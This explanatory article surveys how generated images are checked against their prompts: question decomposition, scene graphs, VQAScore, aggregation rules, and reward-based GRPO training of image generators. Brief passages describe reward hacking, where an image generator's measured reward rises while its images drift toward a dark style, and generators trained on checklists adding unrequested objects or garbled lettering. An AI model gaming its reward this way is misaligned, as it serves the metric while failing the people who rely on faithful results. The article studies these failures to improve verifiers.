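# Checking generated images part by part: question decomposition, object detectors and text recognition as judges and rewards

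## What a single judge misses, and how checks can train an image generator

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most current generators start with random noise and clean it up step by step. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the dominant family, flow matching, works. During training, developers blend a real image x₀ with pure noise x₁ to get xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, where t runs from 0 (all image) to 1 (all noise), and a neural network learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀ from the blend. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the network's predictions back to t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model common in this research, does this in 40 steps. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce any number of images, some of which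 may match the prompt while others do not.

Faithfulness is how far an image shows what its prompt asks for, however good it looks. A beautiful photograph of two apples is unfaithful to a prompt for three. Current generators are much better at making images look good than at making them faithful. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) report in *GenOlympiad* that scores on GenEval, a 2023 benchmark of short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. But their own benchmark has 801 harder prompts with constraints that viewers can check by eye, such as a compass needle that must point at the setting sun. The best text-to-image model in their comparison, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every constraint in only 23.9% of the tasks that they could score.

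### How a score becomes training

A verifier is any procedure, learned or programmed, that decides whether an image meets a requirement. It is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and text and answers in text. A VLM acts as a whole-image judge when it gives one score or verdict for the entire image and prompt. If a verifier outputs a number, a developer can use it to train the generator.

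The usual method is group-relative training, or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It comes from work on language models, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes its spread since mid-2025 through image, video, speech and 3D generation. The generator draws a group of images for one prompt and the verifier scores each of them. The training program then computes an "advantage" for image i from its score Rᵢ and the scores of the whole group:

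Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

An image's advantage is positive if it scores above the group's mean and negative if it scores below. Each update to the network makes the denoising steps that produced positive-advantage images more probable and those that produced negative-advantage images less probable. This doesn't work with flow matching's usual sampler, which makes no random choices after the starting noise and so offers no alternative steps to favour. Liu and colleagues therefore add a little fresh noise at every step, in a way that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. They also penalise the model for moving far from its original version.

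If the verifier gives every image in the group the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a pass/fail verdict, this happens whenever all the images fail, which may be nearly always on a hard prompt. The formula also divides by the standard deviation, which erases the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give advantages of about −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 give exactly the same advantages, although the 0.01 difference may be noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage, and they find that models which score one whole image at a time often give such close scores to similar images of one prompt.

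Best-of-N sampling also uses a verifier, but without any training, by drawing N images and keeping the one the verifier ranks highest. Each image served then takes about N times as much compute. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, calculates that 1,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning save as much compute as they use after about 134,000 prompts, if the alternative is best-of-16.

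A related quantity, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled images is correct. If each image is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a generator that succeeds one time in five succeeds at least once in eight tries about 83% of the time. This is also the highest success rate best-of-N can reach, because a perfect scorer would pick a correct image whenever the batch held one. Real scorers do much worse. Bhatnagar compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version that Liu and colleagues had trained with GRPO, using 398 new prompts and two automatic judges. With a perfect scorer, the untrained model needed seven or eight images per prompt to match one image from the trained model. With scorers that can be used in practice, 32 images were not enough. The difference comes entirely from errors in picking, since the generator was the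 same in both cases.

The typical failure when training on a score is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure does not improve, or even declines. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, attribute it to image rewards being imperfect proxies for human judgement, whereas a program can often check the answer to a mathematics problem directly. Wang and colleagues describe an example with UnifiedReward, a VLM fine-tuned to score images. Its scores rose steadily during training while the generator's pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

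### One number for the whole picture

VIEScore, which Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *VIEScore*, is a typical whole-image score. The instructions ask a VLM to rate, from 0 to 10, how well the image fits its prompt and other conditions, and separately how natural and undistorted it looks. Each of the two sides may have several sub-scores, and the overall score takes the lowest on each side and combines them:

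O = √(min(α₁, …, αᵢ) · min(β₁, …, βᵢ))

Here the α are the sub-scores for fit and the β those for looks. With GPT-4o as the VLM, Ku and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.4 between such scores and human ratings over seven image tasks, close to the 0.45 between human raters. Open models of that period did much worse; LLaVA, one of the better known, reached 0.09. But a judge can correlate this well with human ratings over a varied collection of images and still often tie or misrank two similar images generated from the same prompt, and group-relative training depends on that comparison.

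In a pilot study for *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how a VLM's rating can miss an error. They generated two images from the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it", and only one got the spatial relation right. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open VLM, rated both images by VIEScore's method, and both received 0.848 after the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then asked the same model, "Does the tree partially hide the bench?" The probability it assigned to the word "Yes" was 0.592 for the failed image and 0.914 for the correct one.

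The identical scores may be partly due to a coarse scale. In VIEScore's formula, component scores of nine and eight give √(0.9 × 0.8), or 0.8485. If the number came from those scores, a misplaced bench would change it only by lowering a component score by a full mark. In any case, the model had enough information to rank the two images, but asking it for an overall mark did not elicit that information.

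This is one illustration with two images, not a measurement. It also changes two things at once, since the question became narrower and the answer became a probability instead of a mark out of ten. Because the failed image's probability, 0.592, is above one half, it would have passed along with the good one if Huang and colleagues had taken the likelier word as the answer. The probabilities still put the two images in the right order, which may be enough for group-relative training but doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular image is correct.

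A second example from the same pilot shows how the wording of a request can affect the answer. Huang and colleagues showed BAGEL, a model that both generates and interprets images, a picture of a hand with scissors whose shadow fell in the wrong place. When they asked whether the image had any mistakes, the model replied that the image fulfilled the prompt, but it identified the shadow when they told it that there were mistakes and asked for a diagnosis. They interpret this as a bias towards confirmation. That seems plausible, but a model told to find a fault may also report one in a faultless picture, and a test on a single flawed picture cannot rule this out.

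Larger samples support the worry about ties. *GenArena* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL 8B, a smaller relative of the pilot's judge, on pairs of images in which one was known to be better. When the model scored each image separately from 0 to 10, it gave the better image a higher score in 58.3% of pairs, tied the two in 23.5% and gave the worse one a higher score in 18.2%. The exact rates may differ for images made from a text prompt alone, because this test used edited images.

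Hong and colleagues used 202 pairs of generated images in which one image was clean and the other had visible defects, such as distorted objects. UnifiedReward tied on 92 of the pairs and ranked the defective image higher on 24. A reward based on an object detector, a much narrower check, tied on 143. A detector that finds the right objects in both images provides no basis for scoring them differently. Splitting a judgment into parts can therefore break a tie only if one of the parts checks for the difference between the images.

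### Splitting the judgment

An image generator is given the prompt "three red apples to the left of a blue cup, with a sign that reads FRESH". One image might be correct except that it has only two apples. Another might have all three apples but swap two letters on the sign. A judge that scores the whole image could well give both eight out of ten, and a developer could not learn from the scores what went wrong in either. Separate checks would record a wrong count in the first image and wrong lettering in the second. There are two ways to make such checks, and both suit this prompt.

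| Requirement | Question for a VLM | Check by a specialist tool |
|---|---|---|
| Three apples | Are there exactly three apples? | An object detector draws a box around each apple and a program counts the boxes |
| Red apples, blue cup | Are the apples red? Is the cup blue? | A classifier labels the colour inside each box |
| Apples left of the cup | Are the apples to the left of the cup? | A program compares the positions of the boxes |
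| Sign reads FRESH | Does the sign read FRESH? | A text recogniser outputs the letters and a program compares them with the target |

The middle column contains atomic questions, each testing exactly one object, attribute, count, relation or string. Huang and colleagues have a language model write such questions from the prompt, including "Are there six clouds?" and "Does the sign say LONDON?". A generator they trained on the answers did better on most benchmarks than one they trained on VIEScore. The right-hand column is closer to the approach of Liu and colleagues, who used an object detector as the reward for counts, colours and positions, and a text-accuracy score for lettering.

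A short question can still be hard to answer. Hu and colleagues avoid asking a VLM "are there eight blue caps" because the answer is often wrong. Their pipeline locates the caps, draws a box around each, asks the VLM whether each box contains a blue cap, and uses a program to count them. Bhatnagar found that automatic judges counted accurately up to five objects but not six or seven. How far to split a prompt therefore depends on what the verifier can do, and the prompt's grammar is only a first guide.

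### Three senses of "weak"

The central question is whether a weak verifier, which cannot reliably judge a generator's images as a whole, can supervise that generator when the judgment is split into parts it can check. People could disagree about this largely because "weak" can mean at least three things.

It can mean a smaller model. Size matters because training calls the verifier a very large number of times, and larger verifiers do seem to be somewhat more accurate. In Bhatnagar's human evaluation, best-of-16 selection trailed a single image from the trained generator by 6.5 points when the picker had 8 billion parameters and by 2.3 points when it had 38 billion, though part of that gain may be chance. Size is still a poor guide to accuracy, since the pilot's judge had 30 billion parameters and gave both pictures of the bench the same mark.

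"Weak" can also mean less accurate on whole images, whatever the model's size, and the central question uses the word in this sense. A VLM that often misjudges the full picture of apples, cup and sign may still be right nearly every time about the colour of the cup. The case for splitting depends on this possibility, which has to be tested, and the results could differ between colours, counts and positions.

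Finally, a tool can be weak because it measures only one property. Even a text recogniser that reads the sign without error would give the same score to an image with three apples and an image with none. Similarly, better object detection would not help the detector that tied on 143 of the 202 pairs, because it does not measure whether objects are distorted. Only a further check for distortion could separate those images.

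## Turning a prompt into questions that can be checked

Anyone can split the prompt about the apples, the cup and the sign into questions by reading it, but a developer who trains a generator on ten thousand prompts needs a program to do it. The program's mistakes are hard to repair later, because a judge that answers a wrong question correctly still gives a wrong verdict. Most current methods derive from *TIFA*, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built to evaluate generators, before anyone in this line of work used such questions for training.

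### Elements, questions and a filter

TIFA turns a prompt into questions and answers with a single request to GPT-3, a language model. The request includes 15 examples worked out by hand. The model first lists the prompt's elements, which are its nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and other short phrases. For "A photo of three dogs" these are "photo", "three" and "dogs". It then assigns each element to one of 12 categories, such as animal, colour, counting or spatial relation, and writes two questions about it. The answer to the first should be "yes" if the image is faithful, and the answer to the second is the element. For "three", the questions are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with the numbers one to four as choices for the second.

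Some of the question-answer pairs conflict. For a prompt about a wet dog on a beach next to the ocean, GPT-3 wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, once with the answer "ocean" and once with "beach". TIFA therefore filters the pairs with a second, text-only model, UnifiedQA, which answers each question using the prompt, once by picking from the choices and once in its own words. TIFA keeps a pair if the pick matches GPT-3's answer and the free answer overlaps closely with it (a word-level F1 score above 0.7). UnifiedQA gives both copies of the question about the place the same free answer, so at most one can pass. Hu and colleagues had people examine 1,000 pairs that had passed the filter, and only seven were unreasonable.

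The TIFA benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions covering 4,550 distinct elements, an average of 6.3 questions per prompt. A visual question answering model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share it gets right. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore, a popular measure that compares one vector for the prompt with one for the image. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the newest generator tested was Stable Diffusion 2.1, and TIFA was compared with similarity scores and automatic captions, not with a modern VLM judging the whole image.

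UnifiedQA also checks each question-answer pair separately. It can reject an answer that does not follow from the prompt, but it cannot detect duplicate questions or questions that ask two things at once.

### The Davidsonian Scene Graph

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, found both of these faults in TIFA and similar methods. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" is a compound question, so a "no" could mean that the motorcycle is missing or that it is red. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" are duplicates, so the motorcycle counts twice in the score. They also found a fault in the answering step, where a model asked about an object that is not in the image often answers anyway. For the prompt "A car playing soccer, digital art", one model answered "no" when asked if there was a car and "yes" when asked if the car was playing soccer.

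Their remedy starts from four requirements:

- Each question is atomic.
- The questions together cover everything in the prompt and nothing else.
- No two questions ask the same thing.
- The list records which questions depend on others, so that a program asks about a motorcycle's colour only after it has found a motorcycle.

The name refers to the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired breaking a sentence down into elementary propositions. A language model does this in three steps. It first turns the prompt into numbered tuples. The tuple for an object has one item, the tuple for an attribute has two (the attribute and its object), and the tuple for a relation has three (the relation and two objects). A property of the whole picture, such as bright lighting, stands alone. The model then rewrites each tuple as a yes/no question. Finally, it lists each tuple's parents,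 which are the tuples that must be true before the question makes sense. Cho and colleagues found that three separate requests worked better than one, because each could include more than 20 worked examples instead of fewer than 10.

A person who follows these steps turns the running prompt, "three red apples to the left of a blue cup, with a sign that reads FRESH", into eight questions.

| No. | Tuple | Question | Parents |
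|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apples | Are there apples? | none |
| 2 | cup | Is there a cup? | none |
| 3 | sign | Is there a sign? | none |
| 4 | three, apples | Are there exactly three apples? | 1 |
| 5 | red, apples | Are the apples red? | 1 |
| 6 | blue, cup | Is the cup blue? | 2 |
| 7 | left of, apples, cup | Are the apples to the left of the cup? | 1 and 2 |
| 8 | reads FRESH, sign | Does the sign read FRESH? | 3 |

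The three existence questions are the roots of the dependency graph. The questions about the number and colour of the apples depend on the first, the question about the cup's colour depends on the second, and the question about the lettering depends on the third. The question about the spatial relation depends on both the first and the second, since it involves the apples and the cup.

Suppose the generator draws three red apples and a correct sign on a blue tablecloth but leaves out the cup. The answer to question 2 is "no", so the program skips questions 6 and 7 and records "no" for both. The image passes five of the eight questions. Without the graph, a VLM might see the blue tablecloth and answer that the cup is blue, and the image would pass the question about the cup's colour even though the cup is missing.

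The graph also determines how much each mistake lowers the score. If all eight answers count equally, an image loses three of eight points for a missing cup, four for missing apples and one for a misspelt sign. Nobody chose these weights, which depend on how much the prompt says about each object. Verifier errors spread in the same way, since a VLM that misses a cup in the picture also fails the image on the cup's colour and position.

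Cho and colleagues had experts grade the questions for 30 prompts. The experts judged 96.5% of the new questions atomic, against 78.5% of TIFA's, and 97.5% unique, against 65.4%. Every tuple that people had written for these prompts had a matching question. When GPT-3.5 graded the questions for a larger set of 160 prompts, the gain in uniqueness was smaller, from 73.4% to 90.5%. Some of the difference between the two gains comes from GPT-3.5, which could wrongly count similarly worded questions as duplicates, such as "Is the ostrich standing?" and "Is the ostrich on the couch?"

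The dependency graph is more useful for finding out which requirement an image failed than for giving the image a single score. PaLI, a VLM, matched people's answers on 73.8% of individual questions with the graph and 65.2% without it. But the correlation between PaLI's overall score for an image and human ratings was practically the same, at 0.571 with the graph and 0.570 without it. The gain on individual questions may partly reflect the set-up, because the human annotators had also marked questions about absent objects as invalid.

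An atomic question can still be ambiguous. For one test image, people answered "no" when asked whether a sign said "no dogs", while PaLI answered "yes". Cho and colleagues explain that people took the question to mean that the sign should say only "no dogs". A sign reading FRESH FRUIT would cause the same disagreement over question 8, as would two red apples and a green one over question 5. Stricter wording, such as "Is every apple red?", removes the ambiguity, but the question writer is then deciding something the prompt may have left open.

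### Missing, invented and reversed questions

The test that showed complete coverage used short prompts. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected prompts of up to 570 characters and observed that a language model given a detailed prompt often writes questions about some parts and overlooks others. Their method, Gecko, makes two requests to the model. In the first, the model numbers every word or phrase that an image could show, so that in "A red colored dog" it labels "red colored" as 1 and "dog" as 2. In the second, it writes one question and answer for each number. A program can then find omissions by looking for numbers with no question. In the running prompt, the model should number "three", "red", "apples", "to the left of", "blue", "cup", "sign" and "reads FRESH", which lead to the same eight questions as before.

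Gecko filters out invented questions after generating them, such as whether the cup stands on a table when the prompt never mentions a table. It passes each question and answer to a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text supports another, and discards every pair that scores below 0.005. Wiles and colleagues chose this cut-off after reading low-scoring pairs and finding that those below it were typically invented. Because the threshold is so low, the filter removes only questions that the model rates as having almost no support in the prompt.

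To measure the effect, they started with TIFA and added one change at a time. On prompts from existing datasets, the correlation with people's overall ratings of fit began at 0.32. It rose to 0.34 with the coverage step, to 0.42 with a change in how answers become scores, and to 0.51 with the filter. Invented questions seem to have lowered the correlation more than missing ones did, although the filter came last and might have helped less on its own. The coverage step helped more when people had rated the prompt word by word, raising the correlation from 0.21 to 0.28.

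A question can also be about the right object but treat the wrong answer as correct. One test prompt specified no cars, but the Davidsonian Scene Graph's question writer produced a question about whether there *were* cars. People who rated the overall fit gave full marks to the images from three of the four generators, while people who answered the generated questions gave the same three images only half marks. Both groups presumably saw the pictures equally well, so a better judge would not have helped. The lists that Huang and colleagues use in AlphaGRPO have a category for negatives, in which "A blue vial is not glowing" becomes "Is the vial not glowing?", so that "yes" remains the right answer.

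### Adjectives and visible evidence

Real prompts often contain words that no one can check by looking at the image. Cho and colleagues found that human raters could not reliably answer, or disagreed on, questions such as whether a city was "highly detailed" or an image was "8k". They concluded that a good method should recognise such details and leave them out. The instructions in *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) require yes/no questions that visual evidence can settle, and forbid questions about emotion, aesthetics or anything else subjective. They also order the questions from objects to attributes to relations, and allow more questions for more complex prompts.

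Huang and colleagues instead have the language model translate an adjective into something visible, so "Is the coffee hot?" becomes "Is there steam rising from the cup?" A VLM can answer the new question much more easily, but the requirement has changed, and a perfectly good picture of hot coffee without steam would fail. A generator trained on many such questions could learn to add steam to every hot drink. Leaving the adjective out means the property goes unchecked, while translating it means checking only one sign of the property. Which is worse probably depends on how often the sign and the property fail to occur together. Steam is a fair sign of heat, but it is harder to think of a visible sign for "elegant".

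Their lists can run to dozens of questions, and they discarded prompts that produced more than 50. To test whether fewer questions would work, they had a language model merge each list into at most ten and trained the same generator on the merged lists. It did about as well as with the full lists on TIIF-Bench, a test of instruction following, but much worse on GenEval, where it scored 63.0 instead of 74.3 on spatial relations and 71.8 instead of 82.5 on counting. Before any training the generator had scored 71.0 and 74.0, so training on merged questions made it worse at both. This fits the complaint about the blue motorcycle, since a "no" to a merged question does not show which part was wrong. The experiment is the most direct evidence that atomic questions matter for training as well as for diagnosis, though it changed both the number of questions and their breadth.

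Prompts have also grown longer. TIFA's average 10.5 words, while the 310 difficult prompts that *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) selected from real users average about 430 words and 30 questions each. Their dependency graphs are up to five levels deep, and one question can have as many as ten parents. With prompts this long, the result could depend on which model wrote the questions. Ban and colleagues had used Gemini 3 Pro, so they had GPT-5.4 write a second set for all 310 prompts and scored 11 generators again with the same judge. No generator moved by more than one rank, and the two sets of average scores had a correlation of 0.991, but every score fell by between 0.05 and 0.09.

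A score of 0.85 therefore means little without the list of questions used to produce it. The uniform drop would not harm group-relative training, but two lists that agree on averages over 310 prompts might still rank several images of one prompt differently.

### What the prompt did not request

A list that covers only what the prompt asks for has no question about anything extra in the image. A picture could show the three red apples, the blue cup and the correct sign, along with a pineapple and a second sign covered in gibberish, and still pass all eight questions. A fourth apple, however, would fail the question about the number of apples.

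The Arena group met this problem in its next project. One prompt called for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on a checklist and on human preferences added a solid wooden horse on the table. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that checklists can encourage this, because an extra object makes the requested idea easier to recognise. The group now uses two lists of questions, both worded so that "yes" is the good answer. The first has 182,230 presence questions for 10,000 prompts, about 18 per prompt, on whether the requested content is there. The second has 26,213 absence questions, on whether the image leaves out things it should not contain.

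Some prompts leave room for additions, so a language model first sorts the prompts by how much freedom they allow. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open. Strict prompts get a question for each explicit exclusion, checks on background and style, and a catch-all question on whether the image is "free of prominent objects, scenery, or decorative details" that nobody requested. Neutral prompts get questions only about the constraints they state, and open prompts get none. Of the 10,000 prompts, 3,140 were strict. Two of the researchers labelled 400 other prompts by hand and agreed with the model on strict versus not strict for 89.5% of them. No one audited the presence questions, which Ban and colleagues list as a limitation.

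Unlike the other eight questions, the catch-all requires a VLM to compare the entire picture with the entire prompt, which is whole-image judgment with a yes/no answer. A narrower question, such as "Is there any lettering other than FRESH?", would suit a weak verifier better, but someone has to think to ask it.

This limits every list of questions that a model derives from a prompt. The prompt about the apples gives no reason to ask whether two of them have melted together or whether the cup's shadow falls towards the light. It also doesn't indicate what the user wanted but left out, such as a sign that faces the viewer. Huang and colleagues go somewhat beyond the prompt by adding questions about quality. For "A blue ship moves through the sky" their model writes three questions about what the prompt mentions and five about the rendering, including whether the hull is plausible and whether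 the ship blends into the sky. The rendering questions draw on the language model's general knowledge of ships and of bad pictures. But the model writes them before there is an image, so they cover only defects it can predict. Ban and colleagues already had absence questions when one of their trained generators began to add garbled lettering that no one had requested, in one case on a napkin. They identified the pattern by going through 205 of the generator's failures, and wrote a check for it only afterwards.

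## Answering the questions and turning answers into a score

Once a developer has the eight questions about the apples, the cup and the sign, they have to decide what to record as the VLM's answer to each and how to combine the eight records into one number. These decisions can change the ranking of images as much as the questions do. Alternatively, the developer can put the entire prompt into a single question and use the probability of "yes" as the score.

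### Hard answers and probabilities

TIFA and the Davidsonian Scene Graph both use hard answers, which count as either right or wrong. In TIFA, Hu and colleagues score an image by the share of answers that are right, so eight questions allow only nine scores and ties are common. In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran the scene graph with two current VLMs on three collections of human-rated images. Between 31% and 41% of the images scored exactly 1.0, so the score cannot rank them against each other.

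Before a VLM writes its answer, it assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary, and a program can read the probability of "yes". Huang and colleagues used this probability to distinguish their two pictures of the bench.

The probabilities of "yes" and "no" usually add up to less than one, because the model might also begin its answer with "The" or "There". A developer can correct for this by rescaling:

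s = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If P(yes) is 0.45 and P(no) is 0.05, the raw score is 0.45 even though "yes" is nine times as likely as "no", and the rescaled score is 0.90. Rescaling can mislead when both words are very unlikely, since probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 give 0.67, which looks fairly confident. Ramos and colleagues add up spelling variants such as "yes" and "Yes" but do not rescale, so that an image scores lower when other replies become more likely. There is still some reason to rescale when the images come from one prompt, because the chance that a reply begins with "The" probably has little to do with how many apples the image shows.

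Probabilities can also be coarse. When Ramos and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a small VLM, about whole captions, most of its scores fell close to 0 or 1. Letting a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, reason in words before answering had a similar effect. The reasoning made it better at matching captions to images in pairs, but it also produced ties, and the rank correlation with human ratings on a sample of 600 images fell from 0.727 to 0.677.

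### One question for the whole prompt

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, introduced VQAScore, which places the full prompt in a fixed question: "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

VQAScore scores the whole image without decomposing the prompt. It is the natural alternative to TIFA and the scene graph because it uses the same kind of model but needs no question writer, which could omit or invent a requirement. It also takes only one pass through the VLM, but like other whole-image scores, it doesn't show which requirement failed.

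Lin and colleagues tested the method with existing VLMs and with one they trained, CLIP-FlanT5. In LLaVA-1.5, a popular open model, the image comes before the question and each part of the input can draw only on what precedes it, so the question cannot affect how the model represents the image. CLIP-FlanT5 joins an image encoder to FlanT5, an 11-billion-parameter language model in which every part of the input can influence every other part. It did better than LLaVA-1.5 after training on the same visual questions. This two-way influence may be the reason, but so may FlanT5's earlier training on more than 400 language datasets, many of them hard question-answering sets.

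The hardest test in the comparison was Winoground, which has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A scorer succeeds on an example if it rates each image higher with its own caption than with the other caption, and each caption higher with its own image than with the other image. Random scores succeed on 16.7% of examples and people on 85.5%. When CLIP-FlanT5 answered the questions for every method, VQAScore succeeded on 46.0%, TIFA on 16.0% and the scene graph method on 9.8%. With LLaVA-1.5, VQAScore succeeded on 29.8% and the other two on 15.5% each.

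### The case against decomposition

Lin and colleagues have two objections to question lists. One is that the questions don't preserve who does what. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", the scene graph produced "is the someone happy?", "is there another person?" and "is there a phone?" An image in which the angry person holds the phone would pass all three. The running prompt avoids this problem because it has only one cup and one group of apples. If a prompt asked for a blue cup beside a red cup, "Is the cup blue?" would have no definite answer.

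Their other objection is to hard answers. LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to 80% of the scene graph's Winoground questions that called for "no", and a hard answer hides any doubt behind such a "yes". A further experiment with CLIP-FlanT5 separates the two objections. It gives these success rates on Winoground:

| | Hard answers | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| The scene graph's questions | 9.8% | 28.3% |
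| One question with the whole caption | 15.3% | 46.0% |

VQAScore leads the original scene graph by 36.2 points. Switching to probabilities accounts for between 18.5 and 30.7 of them, depending on which change comes first, so at least half of the lead is unrelated to decomposition. Comparing the 15.3% with the 16.7% for random scores also makes it look worse than it is. A scorer that can only output "yes" or "no" for each whole caption succeeds only if all four of its answers are right, which coin flips would achieve one time in 16.

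Decomposition still trails by 17.7 points in the right-hand column. Ramos and colleagues found one cause when they extracted the scene graph's tuples with Qwen3.5-27B. For 13% of Winoground's caption pairs, both captions produced exactly the same questions, so no judge could tell them apart from the answers. When the model wrote questions directly from the full caption, this happened for 0.5% of pairs. Scoring those questions with probabilities gave a success rate of 64.8%, compared with 75.5% for VQAScore with the same model. Scoring them with hard answers gave only 48.5%.

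Winoground's captions were chosen because their word order matters, and lists of questions work better on ordinary prompts. Lin and colleagues measured how often a matching image outscores a non-matching one on three collections of more typical prompts. With LLaVA-1.5, VQAScore led the scene-graph method by only 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points, even though the latter still used hard answers.

### Picking the best of three to nine images

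*GenAI-Bench* (2024), a follow-up by the group behind VQAScore, measures how well a scorer picks among images generated from the same prompt. Its 1,600 prompts come from professional designers, and about half require skills it calls advanced, such as counting, comparison, negation or telling similar objects apart. For 800 of the prompts, the researchers generated nine images per prompt with each of two image generators, DALL-E 3 and SD-XL, and had three people rate every image from 1 to 5. The table gives the average human rating of the images each method picked.

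| Picked by | DALL-E 3, best of 3 | DALL-E 3, best of 9 | SD-XL, best of 3 | SD-XL, best of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.03 | 4.03 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Scene graph | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.34 | 3.39 |
| PickScore, trained on human preferences | 4.09 | 4.09 | 3.42 | 3.47 |
| VQAScore | 4.16 | 4.25 | 3.43 | 3.56 |
| The human ratings themselves | 4.39 | 4.61 | 3.66 | 3.95 |

With nine images to choose from, VQAScore achieved about 40% of the gain from picking by human ratings. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the same ratings both chose and graded the images in the last row, so images rated too high by chance inflate that row's gain. *GenAI-Bench* claims that VQAScore is two to three times as effective as other methods. That is true compared with the scene graph, but on SD-XL VQAScore gained 0.26 and PickScore gained 0.17, a ratio of 1.5.

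On DALL-E 3, the scene graph trails VQAScore almost entirely because of the advanced prompts, where it gained 0.07 and VQAScore gained 0.28. On basic prompts, which describe only objects, attributes, scenes and relations, the scene graph gained 0.10 and VQAScore gained 0.11. The scene graph again used hard answers, so ties may explain part of the gap.

Results with newer models support this suspicion. Ramos and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B to score the benchmark's images, with questions written from the full caption and answers given as probabilities. On prompts that distinguish between objects of one kind, such as two cats in different places, the question list had a rank correlation of 0.500 with human ratings, and VQAScore had 0.498. Lin and colleagues' first objection was about these prompts. VQAScore remained ahead on counting, with 0.596 to the question list's 0.534.

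When the researchers examined cases where VQAScore disagreed with people, they found that it miscounted large groups, overlooked objects that filled only a small part of the picture, and misread ambiguous phrases, such as by taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs. Asking a separate question about a small object directs the VLM to it but does not make the object larger or easier to count.

### Ways of combining the answers

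TIFA's arithmetic mean gives partial credit. Two alternatives are the geometric mean, which for eight questions is (s₁ · s₂ · … · s₈)^(1/8), and a rule that an image passes only if every answer clears a cut-off. Suppose image A is right except for a misspelt sign, and the VLM gives a probability of 0.95 on seven questions and 0.10 on the one about the lettering. Image B is correct but hazy, and the VLM gives 0.80 on all eight.

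| Rule | Image A, misspelt sign | Image B, correct but hazy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| All must pass, with a cut-off of 0.5 | fail | pass |

The arithmetic mean ranks the flawed image higher because seven confident answers outweigh one clear failure. The geometric mean ranks the images correctly. If the probabilities were accurate and independent, their product would be the chance that the image meets every requirement, and taking the eighth root only makes prompts of different lengths easier to compare. But the geometric mean is also more sensitive to the verifier's mistakes. One mistaken 0.01 alongside seven scores of 0.95 lowers the geometric mean to 0.54 and the arithmetic mean only to 0.83. When answers are scored only 0 or 1, one zero makes the geometric mean zero, so it becomes the all-must-pass rule.

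The all-must-pass rule is suited to checking whether an image is correct, but like any pass/fail score, it gives group-relative training no signal when every image in a group fails.

Cho and colleagues fail a child question whenever its parent fails. This rule can change the score when answers are averaged, but not when every question must pass, because the failed parent already fails the image. Applying the rule to probabilities can also make the score jump. Suppose the VLM gives the cup a probability of 0.51, and its colour and position 0.90 each. The three questions then add 2.31 to the total. At 0.49 the cup fails, both children drop to zero, and the three questions add only 0.49. If there are eight questions in all, a change of 0.02 in one probability has lowered the mean by 0.23. Multiplying each child's probability by its parent's would avoid the jump.

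### How errors add up

Suppose, for illustration, that a VLM answers "yes" 95% of the time when an image meets a requirement and 10% of the time when it doesn't, and that its errors are independent. A correct image then passes all eight questions with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. An image with only a misspelt sign passes with probability 0.95⁷ × 0.10, or 7%. If one image in ten is correct and the rest have one defect each, nearly half of the images that pass are defective.

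A whole-image judge that accepted 66% of correct images and 7% of those with one defect would do equally well. Splitting the judgment helps under this rule only if the same VLM does worse than those rates when asked about the whole prompt.

Under the mean of hard answers, the correct image has an expected score of 0.95 and the defective one 0.84, a gap of 0.11, and the noise in each score is nearly as large. In comparisons of one image of each kind, the mean ranks the correct image higher 70% of the time, ties the two 24% of the time and ranks the correct image lower 6% of the time. The corresponding rates for all-must-pass are 62%, 36% and 2%, so it produces fewer reversals but more ties.

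Longer question lists make this worse. With N questions, the expected gap for one defect is 0.85/N, or about 0.03 for the 30 questions that Arena-T2I Hard averages. A correct image would pass all 30 only 21% of the time. The VLM would have to recognise 98.6% of the requirements that an image meets to bring this back to 66%.

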